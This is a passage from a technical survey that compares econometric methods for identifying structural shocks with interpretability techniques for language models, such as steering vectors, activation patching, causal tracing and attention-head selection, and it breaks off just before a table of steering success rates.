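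The architecture does not order two concepts at the same site. Hostility and informality at layer 10 of token 50, for example, are both read from the same vector. Suppose their directions have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). Adding one unit of hostility then raises the informality reading by 0.6. A researcher could subtract the overlap from the hostility vector, which would assign everything the two share to informality, or from the informality vector, which would assign it to hostility. Either choice is again a recursive ordering, and the forward pass gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Reading one concept at layer 10 and the other at layer 20 doesn't solve the problem, because both concepts may be present at both layers.

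Even the right order may not be enough when working from recorded activations. Economists often isolate a shock by regressing a variable on earlier variables and keeping the remainder. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* shows that if nonlinear functions of those earlier variables can still predict the remainder, the estimated effect may have the wrong sign. A transformer's activations depend on earlier ones in a highly nonlinear way, which is a good reason to intervene directly.

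### Restrictions on signs and on the long run

Sign restrictions require less of the researcher, who states only the direction of certain responses and keeps every $B$ that agrees, so the result is a range. In the small system, requiring a concept shock to raise both the concept and the tone allows any immediate effect on the tone from 0 to 1.08. If the text shock must also raise both variables, the effect lies either between 0 and 0.4 or between 1 and 1.08. The second range appears because the two shocks now have to satisfy the same conditions and cannot be told apart.

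Researchers can also check that the intervention makes the model more likely to use words that express the concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures a concept's expression by adding up the probabilities of tokens that verbalise it. A refusal vector, for example, should make "cannot" and "won't" more likely. This check is a credible way to reject bad vectors, but many wrong ones would pass. For instance, an informality vector might make insults more likely as well as informal words.

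The sign of a vector's effect can also depend on the prompts. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a vector built to favour correct answers on two sets of questions in Gemma-3-4B-PT, a small open model. The vector favoured the correct answer when the model already gave that answer more probability, but favoured the wrong answer when the model gave that one more. It seems to have strengthened whichever answer was already more probable. Researchers who checked the sign only on questions that the model usually gets right would have accepted it as a vector for correctness.

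Long-run restrictions separate shocks by how long their effects last. An economist may assume, for instance, that a change in demand affects output for a few years while a change in technology affects it permanently. According to Wróblewska and Kwiatkowski, this approach is limited because, if $n$ variables share $r$ long-run relationships, at most $r$ of the shocks can be purely temporary. In the small system both shocks fade away, so the restriction doesn't rule out any possible $B$.

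In a language model, a single word chosen because of a stylistic push stays in the context and can redirect the rest of the text. This makes it hard to defend the assumption that a change of style fades while a change of topic persists. The assumption would also defeat the purpose of the experiment, which is partly to measure how long the effect lasts through the impulse response.

### A prompt as an instrument

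An external instrument is a variable that moves the shock of interest and affects the outcome in no other way. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* states this exclusion condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{t+h} \mid X_t, Z_t] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{t+h} \mid X_t]$$

where $X$ is the shock, $Z$ the instrument and $Y$ the outcome. Once we know the shock, the instrument must not improve our prediction of the outcome. The economist then divides the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the variable that sets the scale of the shock. The instrument can be crude. A historical record that shows only when large positive and negative surprises occurred will do, provided that it satisfies the exclusion condition.

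A contrasting prompt looks like a promising instrumental variable for a concept's activation. A researcher could randomly assign a hostile instruction to half of the runs and a neutral one to the rest, then record the hostility reading at some layer and the tone of the answer. Random assignment rules out common causes of the instruction and the tone, and the instruction will almost certainly change the reading.

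The instruction also affects the output through paths that bypass the concept. Suppose it raises the concept by 0.5 and separately raises the tone by 0.3. If the concept's true effect on tone is 0.4, the tone rises by 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.5. Dividing this by the 0.5 rise in the concept gives an estimated effect of 1, two and a half times the true value. Repeating the experiment would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

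Such paths exist in any transformer, because later tokens can attend directly to the words of the instruction. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) provide evidence that these paths matter. They asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to reason about moral dilemmas either as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, or as a utilitarian, who judges it by the welfare it produces. Another model scored each answer on both frameworks. The instructions worked well, raising the requested framework's score and lowering the other's.

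Xu and Sun then gave the models a neutral prompt but replaced the activations at every layer of its last token with those from the instructed run. This reproduced the instructed model's prediction for the next token. But the full answer shifted towards the requested framework, relative to the other framework, by at most a tenth as much as it did under the instruction. Most of the instruction's influence must have come from its own tokens while the model generated the rest of the answer. If replacing the activations at every layer of one token cannot reproduce the effect, a single direction at one of those layers is unlikely to satisfy the exclusion condition.

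The gap between prompting and steering depends on the target. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), prompting Llama 3.1 8B to imitate public figures scored 89.1, while steering scored 51.4. For personality traits, prompting scored 87.9 and steering 90.8. Prompting probably does better on public figures because imitating them requires facts and opinions that one vector is unlikely to supply. The similar scores for personality traits do not prove that the prompt works through the steering direction, since different mechanisms can produce similar scores.

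Holding all the other activations at their values from the neutral run would restore the exclusion condition, but this is activation patching, which makes the instrument unnecessary. Contrasting prompts are more useful for building a concept direction and setting a benchmark for what steering should achieve.

### Changing variance and non-Gaussian shocks

Two other schemes look for statistical patterns in the data. The first assumes that the variances of the shocks change between periods while their immediate effects stay the same. Suppose the variance of the concept disturbance rises from 1 to 4 in heated conversations. The covariance matrix becomes

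$$\Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 1.64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 - \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only the concept disturbance has changed, so the whole difference comes from it. Dividing 1.2 by 3 gives the true effect of 0.4. If both variances had quadrupled, the second matrix would be four times the first and would add no information. The method therefore requires the variances to change by different proportions.

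Even then, the shocks are unlabeled. Wróblewska and Kwiatkowski give an example in which two matrices $B$ contain the same two shocks in opposite order and fit the same pair of covariance matrices. The second variable's immediate response to the first shock is 0.5 in one matrix and −5 in the other.

The second statistical scheme assumes that the shocks are independent and that at most one of them follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Katsouris explains that Gaussian errors contain no information beyond their covariances, so only non-Gaussian errors can distinguish between the many matrices that fit. Suppose two shocks are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, but the difference is zero whenever the sum is not. This dependence shows that the sum and difference are mixtures of the underlying shocks. *Identification by non-Gaussianity in structural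 threshold and smooth transition vector autoregressive models* (Virolainen, 2024) extends the method to economies that move between regimes. It recovers the shocks up to their order and sign, so an economist still needs outside information to say which is which.

The counterpart is an algorithm that searches recorded activations for independent components. Song and colleagues' model is of this kind, though it also assumes sparse links between concepts. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes linearity. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* gives an example in which two shocks each contribute half the variance of one variable, and a second variable is a slightly nonlinear function of the difference between the shocks. The standard procedure attributes all the variance of the first variable to a single shock, and no test on the data can detect the mistake. Identification from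 changing variance can also find an effect where none exists. These problems are serious for transformers, which are highly nonlinear.

*A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (Virolainen, 2026) replaces the linearity assumption with others. The shocks must follow a particular family of distributions, and an observed outside variable must change the shape of those distributions. In an application to oil prices and US industrial production, that variable is an index of economic uncertainty. For a language model it might be the genre of the text, but genre would have to alter how much the concepts vary without affecting the activations in any other way, which seems unlikely.

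Statistical methods may still be a good source of candidates, because an interpretability researcher can push the model along an unnamed component and see what happens. An economist who finds an unnamed shock can only compare its estimated effects with theory.

### What setting an activation leaves open

If we choose the token and strength of an intervention in advance, its timing is exogenous, since nothing in the system determines it. But this only establishes the effect of adding a particular vector, not that the vector represents the concept it is named after.

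*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) adds the concept to the text-generating process as a hidden variable and defines an intervention on that variable, while acknowledging that language models do not normally have one. Adding a vector is equivalent to this intervention only if the vector changes that variable and nothing else that affects the outcome. Xu and Sun borrow the term "fat-handed" from philosophy for an intervention that changes both the intended variable and another one that affects the outcome.

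Suppose a vector raises hostility by 1 and informality by 0.5, and each unit of informality adds 0.2 to the tone. The experiment will correctly show that the vector raises the tone by 0.5, but 0.1 of that comes from informality. Attributing the whole effect to hostility is therefore wrong, and neither randomisation nor more runs will correct the error.

### How researchers build concept directions

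The meaning of a vector depends on the contrast that produced it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed vectors for 500 concepts. For each one, it recorded a model's activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, then subtracted the mean activation for 100 unrelated nouns. The average cosine between pairs of vectors was 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in a space with 5,376 dimensions. Many pairs of concepts therefore overlap far more than chance would produce.

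A text can mention a concept without asking the model to talk about it. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method and reports that, in later layers, a concept's reading stays above its baseline even when the prompt tells the model not to think about the concept. The model may have failed to suppress the concept, or the direction may partly record that the prompt mentioned it.

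The choice of baseline also affects what a concept vector represents. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered a model with vectors for mathematical concepts. When the baseline was one collection of generic mathematics, strong steering made the model write in the style of a derivation, whatever the concept, because the vectors represented that style as well as the topic.

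Instead of subtracting means, a researcher can train a classifier to separate two sets of activations and use its weights, or apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most. All three methods sometimes give almost the same direction, as Xu and Sun found for their ethical frameworks. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors built from the same data with different prompt templates, although the vectors had similar average effects.

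Sometimes no single vector is adequate. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) attributes 42% of the variation in direction to real differences in how a concept appears across contexts. Reweighting the prompts hardly changed the vector, so collecting better examples would not have helped. A model can also encode a concept nonlinearly. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), subtracting means then fails even though the information is present. When steering has no effect, the cause may therefore be the method used to construct the vector rather than the absence of the concept from the model.

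### Different vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For a small push $\alpha v$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ (the Jacobian) holds the sensitivity of every score to every coordinate of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

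$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ works as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is sound, but such a $v_0$ may not exist. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ has to satisfy the equation for all of them. The models also have far more output tokens than activation coordinates, so $J$ need not have any nonzero vectors in its null space. To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations vary noticeably, and found about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But pushing activations along a direction the model rarely uses could still have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between how much activations vary along a direction and how much that direction affects the output.

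They also tested the idea on Llama and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. In a second test, they compared mean-difference vectors with PCA vectors. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

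However, the full outputs were not equivalent. In Qwen, the steering vector for truthfulness moved the next-token scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the shifts from adding perpendicular vectors were 27 to 53% smaller than those from replacing the steering vector with a random one. Geometry explains much of this difference. If $v$ and $v_\perp$ have length one, $v$ is at a distance of 1 from $v + v_\perp$ but about 1.41 from an unrelated vector of length one. A model that was equally sensitive to all directions would therefore show a reduction of 29%, and the reductions in Qwen were between 27 and 33%.

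The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a score for one trait cannot tell us which vector we have. Measuring more outcomes rules out more candidate vectors. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* steered with a parent concept's vector on texts about one of its subconcepts. When the model reread its own text without steering, the reading of the parent concept had risen by 0.21 standard deviations. The frequency of the parent's name also changed. Yet a judge comparing the texts saw no difference in 95 to 98% of cases, so the steering would have counted as a success by the reading alone but a failure by the judge alone.

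### Editing a graded variable

A more demanding test sets a concept to several values and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) did this in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* with verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours the structure of "gave a book to her" over that of "gave her a book". Language models, like people, tend to repeat a sentence structure they have just encountered, and the verb's bias affects how strongly they do so. The researchers averaged activations from contexts containing sentences with these structures into steering vectors, then added the vectors at the verb of a new sentence without context.

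To edit the bias, they first fitted a regression that predicts it from a compressed version of the vector, $\hat\eta = \beta_0 + \beta^\top z$. The smallest change to $z$ that moves the prediction to a chosen value $\eta^*$ is

$$\Delta z = \frac{\eta^* - \hat\eta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}\,\beta$$

With $\beta = (3, 4)$, for example, a change of $(0.12, 0.16)$ raises the prediction by 1, because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

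Zhou and colleagues compared the unedited vectors with two kinds of edit. One reversed each verb's bias, so that 0.8 became 0.2, and the other gave every verb the same extreme bias. If the direction controls verb bias, the relationship between a verb's original bias and the model's later preference should reverse under the first edit and disappear under the second. Both happened in Llama-2-13B. This pattern is much stronger evidence than a single successful intervention, because a vector that only favoured one structure would have shifted the model's preference the same way for every verb.

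It still does not rule out a close correlate of bias, because the dataset contained only 22 verbs, and any other property that rises and falls with bias across those verbs would have changed too.

Another experiment in the study shows that a model may not ordinarily use a variable that a researcher can edit. In people and in language models, a surprising combination of verb and structure affects the next sentence more than an expected one does, as though they learned from the error. Zhou and colleagues found a direction for this surprise, and editing it changed the model's preferences in the expected way. But the unedited vectors did not produce the larger effect for surprising sentences.

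### Random and related-concept controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations will disturb the model, so a norm-matched control adds a random vector of the same length at the same site. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used such controls to test whether one direction determines which language a model writes in, across seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, Srivastav applied PCA to activations from parallel sentences in two languages and selected the component that best separated the languages.

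In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese with a language vector at one layer raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while a random vector of equal length raised it to only 0.027. Steering from Chinese to English lowered the share from 0.890 to 0.001, while the random vector lowered it to only 0.866. Removing the language component from Chinese runs had little effect in the early and middle layers, but at the final layer it lowered the share to 0.176. This suggests that the language direction is part of how the model chooses a language, though Srivastav does not claim that it is the only part.

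With perturbations of matched size, the PCA vector produced Chinese in 24.5% of English-to-Chinese cases, and the mean-difference vector did so in 11.2%. The two ways of computing the vector were therefore not interchangeable, in contrast to Venkatesh and Kurapath's results for traits.

Steering also affected the format of the answers. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering moved the reasoning into Chinese 98% of the time and reduced accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format, and 92.5% of the valid answers were correct. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, so a measure of language alone would have ranked it best. The random control cannot detect these side effects of the language vector, but it does help in choosing the steering strength, which the next section discusses.

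Random vectors can also have systematic effects. In Xu and Sun's experiments, a random vector lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, so it seemed to cause a shift towards Kantianism. Without the random-vector control, a researcher might have attributed the same shift to a Kantian vector.

A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to every concept, which makes it an easy competitor to beat. It can rule out a general disturbance but not a neighbouring concept. For that purpose, Xu and Sun propose the competing-target test, which builds a second vector in the same way for a rival concept. If $Y_t(v)$ is the target's score after steering with $v$, the specificity of the target vector $v_t$ against its rival $v_{\bar t}$ is

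$$\text{Spec}(t) = Y_t(v_t) - Y_t(v_{\bar t})$$

They averaged this over the two frameworks and set one twelfth of a point as the smallest useful difference. The instructions separated the frameworks by three quarters of a point to one point. In the main experiment, the vectors separated them by less than a twelfth of a point in every model at both positive strengths. At the higher strength, between a twentieth and a third of the vector pairs gave word-for-word identical answers, so no judge could have found a difference between them.

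Each vector contrasts a request to apply a particular framework with a neutral prompt, so it contains both the general instruction to apply a framework and the choice of framework. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors can be written as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is the shared part and $d$ is the specific part. The specific part accounted for only 5 to 8% of the squared length. The shared part closely resembled the effect of asking for an unnamed ethical framework. It moved answers towards Kant on its own, and the utilitarian vectors contained it, so they also tended to move answers that way.

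The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, although 24 more gave the same result for one recipe at the higher strength. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, did pass the test. They share much less, and each moved answers towards its own tone. At twice their natural length, they had 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting.

For concepts that overlap heavily, Xu and Sun's results favour the specific direction $d$, which contrasts the two concepts with each other instead of with a neutral prompt. With a larger push, it recovered 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting without damaging the answers too much. But a vector that contrasts hostility with informality measures the effect of being hostile *rather than* informal, so it provides little information about the effect of hostility relative to the model's ordinary behaviour.

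A researcher tracing an impulse response can keep the original vector, add a rival vector of the same length at the same token in a separate run, and compare the two responses at every later token. Suppose a hostility vector raises the tone score by 0.4 at first and by 0.2 two tokens later, while an informality vector raises it by 0.1 and then by 0.2. Only the early response distinguishes hostility from informality. The comparison covers only the rival that the researcher chose, so testing another, such as general unpleasantness, would need a separate control.

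## Choosing the layer and component

A vector that separates a concept from competing concepts at one layer may have almost no effect at another, and the best layer is hard to guess. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), steering for refusal worked best at layer 20 in a Qwen model, layer 10 in a Llama model and layer 8 in a Mistral model. Researchers often search for a site with activation patching, which can test every layer, attention head and MLP in turn, though the best site for patching is not always the best for steering.

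### The patching procedure

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the example of finding which parts of a model recall that the Colosseum is in Rome.

1. Write two prompts that match except for the property of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
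2. Run the model on the first prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the second prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the same layer and position.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the first prompt's answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every site in the sweep.

For the fourth step, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between the logits of the two answers, here "Rome" minus "Paris". If $D$ stands for this difference, the patch has a normalized effect of

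$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}} - D_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 3 on the Colosseum prompt and −2 on the Louvre prompt, and a patch raises the latter to 1. The effect is 3/5 = 0.6. Probability is a worse measure because it cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 before patching, so a head that works against that name could lower it by at most 0.03. The logit difference detected both heads of this kind, but the probability score detected only one. The choice of score does not always matter this much. On one task, *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same ranking of components under two other scores.

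The pair of prompts determines what the sweep can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the components that track the language, and patching from the Louvre prompt locates those that track the landmark. Neither finds a component whose activation is the same on both prompts, such as one that represents the answer being a place. The result also depends on which token position is patched. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) told two models the name of a dog and then asked for it. Patching at the word "dog" in the question recovered none of the answer at any layer, whereas patching at the name recovered all of it up to the late layers.

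Two simple checks can catch faulty patching code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) ran its code without replacing anything and confirmed that the output stayed exactly the same. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found effects above 1 when patching the first layer of StableLM, took them as a sign that the patch was invalid, and discarded the results.

### Restoring and corrupting

Patching can run in two directions. If the first prompt produces the behaviour and the second does not, copying from the first to the second tests which activations are enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests which activations the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a three-part circuit that the answers can differ. Component C produces the output and reads A and B:

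| How C works | Restore only A | Corrupt only A |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Restoring alone will miss A in the first circuit, and corrupting alone will miss it in the second, so finding no effect with one method is a reason to try the other. Adding a concept vector to a neutral prompt is closer to restoring, because it tests whether the vector is enough to produce the behaviour.

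Restoring also tends to favour late sites. Suppose one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the prediction, because its saved value already reflects the information the head copied. A high score at a late layer therefore does not show that the information originated there.

### Paths and gradients

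An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so its score combines the effects of all routes to the output. Path patching isolates one route by giving the patched value to a single later component and the original value to all the others. It can therefore distinguish a head that acts only through a second head from one that also acts directly, which ordinary patching cannot. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time to recover the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. When they corrupted the repeated name, they found at most one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the other names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three, so a better choice of corruption can sometimes make up for not isolating a route.

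The cost of a sweep grows with the number of sites, so the 1,200 attention heads of GPT2-xl take 1,200 patched runs per pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient. For a score $M$, an activation $a$ and a patch that changes it by $\delta$, the true effect is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Attribution patching gets the gradient for every component from one backward pass. Its estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. If $M(a) = 3a - a^2$ and $a$ starts at zero, attribution patching predicts an effect of 3 for $\delta = 1$, but the true effect is 2. For $\delta = 4$, it predicts 12, but the true effect is −4.

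Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear layers *after* the patched component. Corrections based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. Their alternative adds the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ holds the curvature of the whole downstream computation. They also compare the size of this term with the original estimate:

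$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the example, $\tilde R$ is 0.33 for the small change and 1.33 for the large one. Values near 1 or above mean that even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang suggest estimating every component from the gradient, then correcting only those with a high $\tilde R$. Each correction takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. A version that splits the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. For a short list of candidates, running the patches is still simpler.

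### Causal tracing and what has changed since

Much of this method goes back to the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues (2022). As Zhang and Nanda describe it, Meng's team added strong random noise to the embeddings of a factual prompt's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". They then restored the original activations at a few adjacent layers and measured how far the right answer recovered. It recovered most when they restored the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), this result identified the main site where the model stores and retrieves facts, and made it possible to edit them there.

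Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across settings, peaks were two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. One likely reason is that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing the fact. In a separate test on names, certain attention heads put 58% of their attention on the right name in ordinary prompts. With noise, they put 26% on one name and 21% on the other.

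They also found that restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together had a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times that of restoring the same layers separately and summing the effects. The peak therefore measures the effect of the whole window, not of the layer at its centre. They recommend replacing words instead of adding noise, and trying single layers before windows.

Both older practices are still in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restores windows of layers because single layers contribute so little. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adds noise, but looks within layers at "experts", the subnetworks among which some models route each token. It uses one sweep to choose layer 44 of a Qwen3 model, then tests individual experts there on held-out prompts, with other active experts in the same layer as controls.

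The larger change is that researchers have become less willing to assume that a fact is stored at the layer where the traced effect peaks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three wordings, and the effect peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. It also cites a 2023 result that the best layer for *editing* a fact is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. These results are a good reason to choose a steering layer by testing steering at several candidates, and to use patching only to narrow the candidates.

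### Depth as a time axis

A forward pass has an order of its own, from the lowest layer to the highest, so we can trace an impulse response through the layers of a single token. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, belong to a line of work that treats depth as discrete time. If we add a small vector $v$ at layer $\ell$, the change $k$ layers later is approximately

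$$\Delta h^{(\ell+k)} \approx J_{\ell+k-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}J_{\ell}\,v$$

where each matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of one layer's output to its input. Here $k$ has the role that the horizon has in economics, although it counts layers and not tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) measured such a response: small perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, kept a steady size through the middle of the network, and shrank again near the end.

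A layer sweep produces a different curve, which shows the effect on one fixed outcome, the model's output, as the layer of the intervention varies. In an economic model with constant coefficients, the two curves contain the same information, since a shock in March has the same effect in June as a shock in April has in July. In a transformer, however, every layer has its own weights. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in three large models the $J$ matrices mainly rotate their input in early layers and become nearly symmetric in late ones. Measuring the effect at layer 15 of an intervention at layer 5 therefore gives little information about the effect at layer 25 of an intervention at layer 15.

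The distinction between a pulse and a sustained intervention also applies to depth. Let $x$ be how strongly the last token's vector represents the task "translate into Spanish". Suppose $x$ starts at zero, and each layer halves it and then, if the prompt contains correct translations, attention adds 1. Over four layers $x$ takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, while in a prompt without translations it stays at zero. Copying only the first value into the run without translations is a pulse in depth. It gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which is 7% of the difference between the runs by the last layer. Copying the value after every layer gives 1.875 at the end. This is a sustained intervention, because at each layer it also supplies what attention would have added from the other tokens.

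A large effect from patching every later layer is therefore expected. The vector after the last layer determines the next-token prediction, so replacing that vector alone reproduces the first run's prediction exactly. It is more interesting to compare patching every later layer with patching only one.

### Function vectors at one layer and at all layers

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) makes this comparison for function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the outputs of attention heads. The paper examines whether such a vector works by recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task naturally.

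Their prompts contained ten examples of a task followed by a new word. The task was changing verbs from present to past tense for Qwen2.5-7B, and translating from English to Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B. A second version of each prompt had the same words, but with the answers shuffled among the examples. To build the vector, Shih and colleagues selected the heads whose outputs most improved the answers on shuffled prompts, and averaged those outputs over 45 correct prompts. They then added a multiple of the vector to shuffled prompts at the last token, at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama. (A block is a layer's attention and MLP together.)

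The outcome was the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, over 64 new prompts per model. Patching the last token from the correct prompt, at the chosen block and all later ones, raised this margin by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 nats in Llama. That is equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about 82 and 14. With this gain set to 1, the other interventions had the following effects:

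| Intervention on the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at all later blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Patch at one block | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change, scaled up to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

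The "natural change" is the difference between the last token's vectors in the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.80) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.22). Effective steering at these sites was therefore very different from restoring the model's normal activation there.

The model's own activations may still matter even though the one-block patch failed. The heads behind the function vectors are all in block 13 or later, so at block 7 or 8 the last token probably held little information about the task from the examples. After a single patch, the remaining blocks also still process the shuffled examples, as in the invented translation system.

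The vector could work the same way at natural size as it does when enlarged, even though its effects at natural size are small. If the effect grew in proportion to the vector's length, Qwen's 0.007 would become about 0.56 at 77 times natural size, close to the measured 0.544. Llama's 0.017 would become 0.43, about half of what Shih and colleagues measured. This is only a rough check because neither small effect is distinguishable from zero, but it is consistent with a weak and nearly proportional response in Qwen.

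In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked, but in Qwen the vector for another task did at least as well. Success in Qwen is therefore weak evidence of which task the vector represents.

In another experiment, Shih and colleagues tested whether the model quickly turns an added vector into a lasting task state of its own. They added a vector at its usual block and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the blocks in between had computed from it. They used four tasks and seven effective vectors in each of two models. In all 14 cases, subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they waited until blocks 22–24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18–25 of 32 in Llama. The effect seems to depend on the added vector itself for most of the forward pass.

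This test cannot isolate a task state even in the late layers, because comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer by the depth at which the task-specific effect survived. Subtracting the whole vector also works as intended only if the whole vector is still there. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the part of a perturbation lying along the injected direction shrinks over later layers. If 60% of that part is gone, subtracting the original vector leaves −0.6 times the vector, which could itself suppress the effect.

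A third test reassigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels. The unsteered models mostly followed the new assignment, but the vector's effect did not reverse with it, which is evidence against a general "correct answer" signal.

Shih and colleagues chose one task, one block and one token position per model because steering worked well there, so their results do not show how common the pattern is. They also report that, in one case, an edit at one layer did redirect later computation in models trained to write out their intermediate states. But other studies have also found weak effects from patching a single layer. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* found effects near zero at every depth in LLaMA-2 13B, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reported average recovery between 0.10 and 0.30. When patching has little effect at any layer, the information may be spread over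 several layers or positions rather than missing from the model.

### Attention heads for concepts spread over long answers

The experiments so far measure a patch's effect on one short answer. But a concept such as verse or sycophancy affects a whole response, so no single token captures it. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads by their effect on complete responses.

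They start with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "prose" and "verse", and let the model answer both. They then run the original prompt, replace the output $z$ of one head with its value from the contrasting prompt, and calculate how probable each of the two recorded answers has become:

$$\log \pi(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z_{\text{contrast}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z_{\text{contrast}})$$

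Here $\pi$ is the probability of an entire response $r$ after the prompt $p$. Strictly, the effect of the patch is this value minus the value without the patch, but the unpatched value is the same for every head, so it does not affect the ranking. Because the responses are given, the researchers can score the heads without generating new text or using a judge. They rank the heads by average score and steer the top few per cent.

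They tested the method on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs of prompts for each task. They compared five ways of choosing heads and three ways of steering them, with 12 numbers of heads and 10 strengths. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the highest mark for the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The average success rates were:

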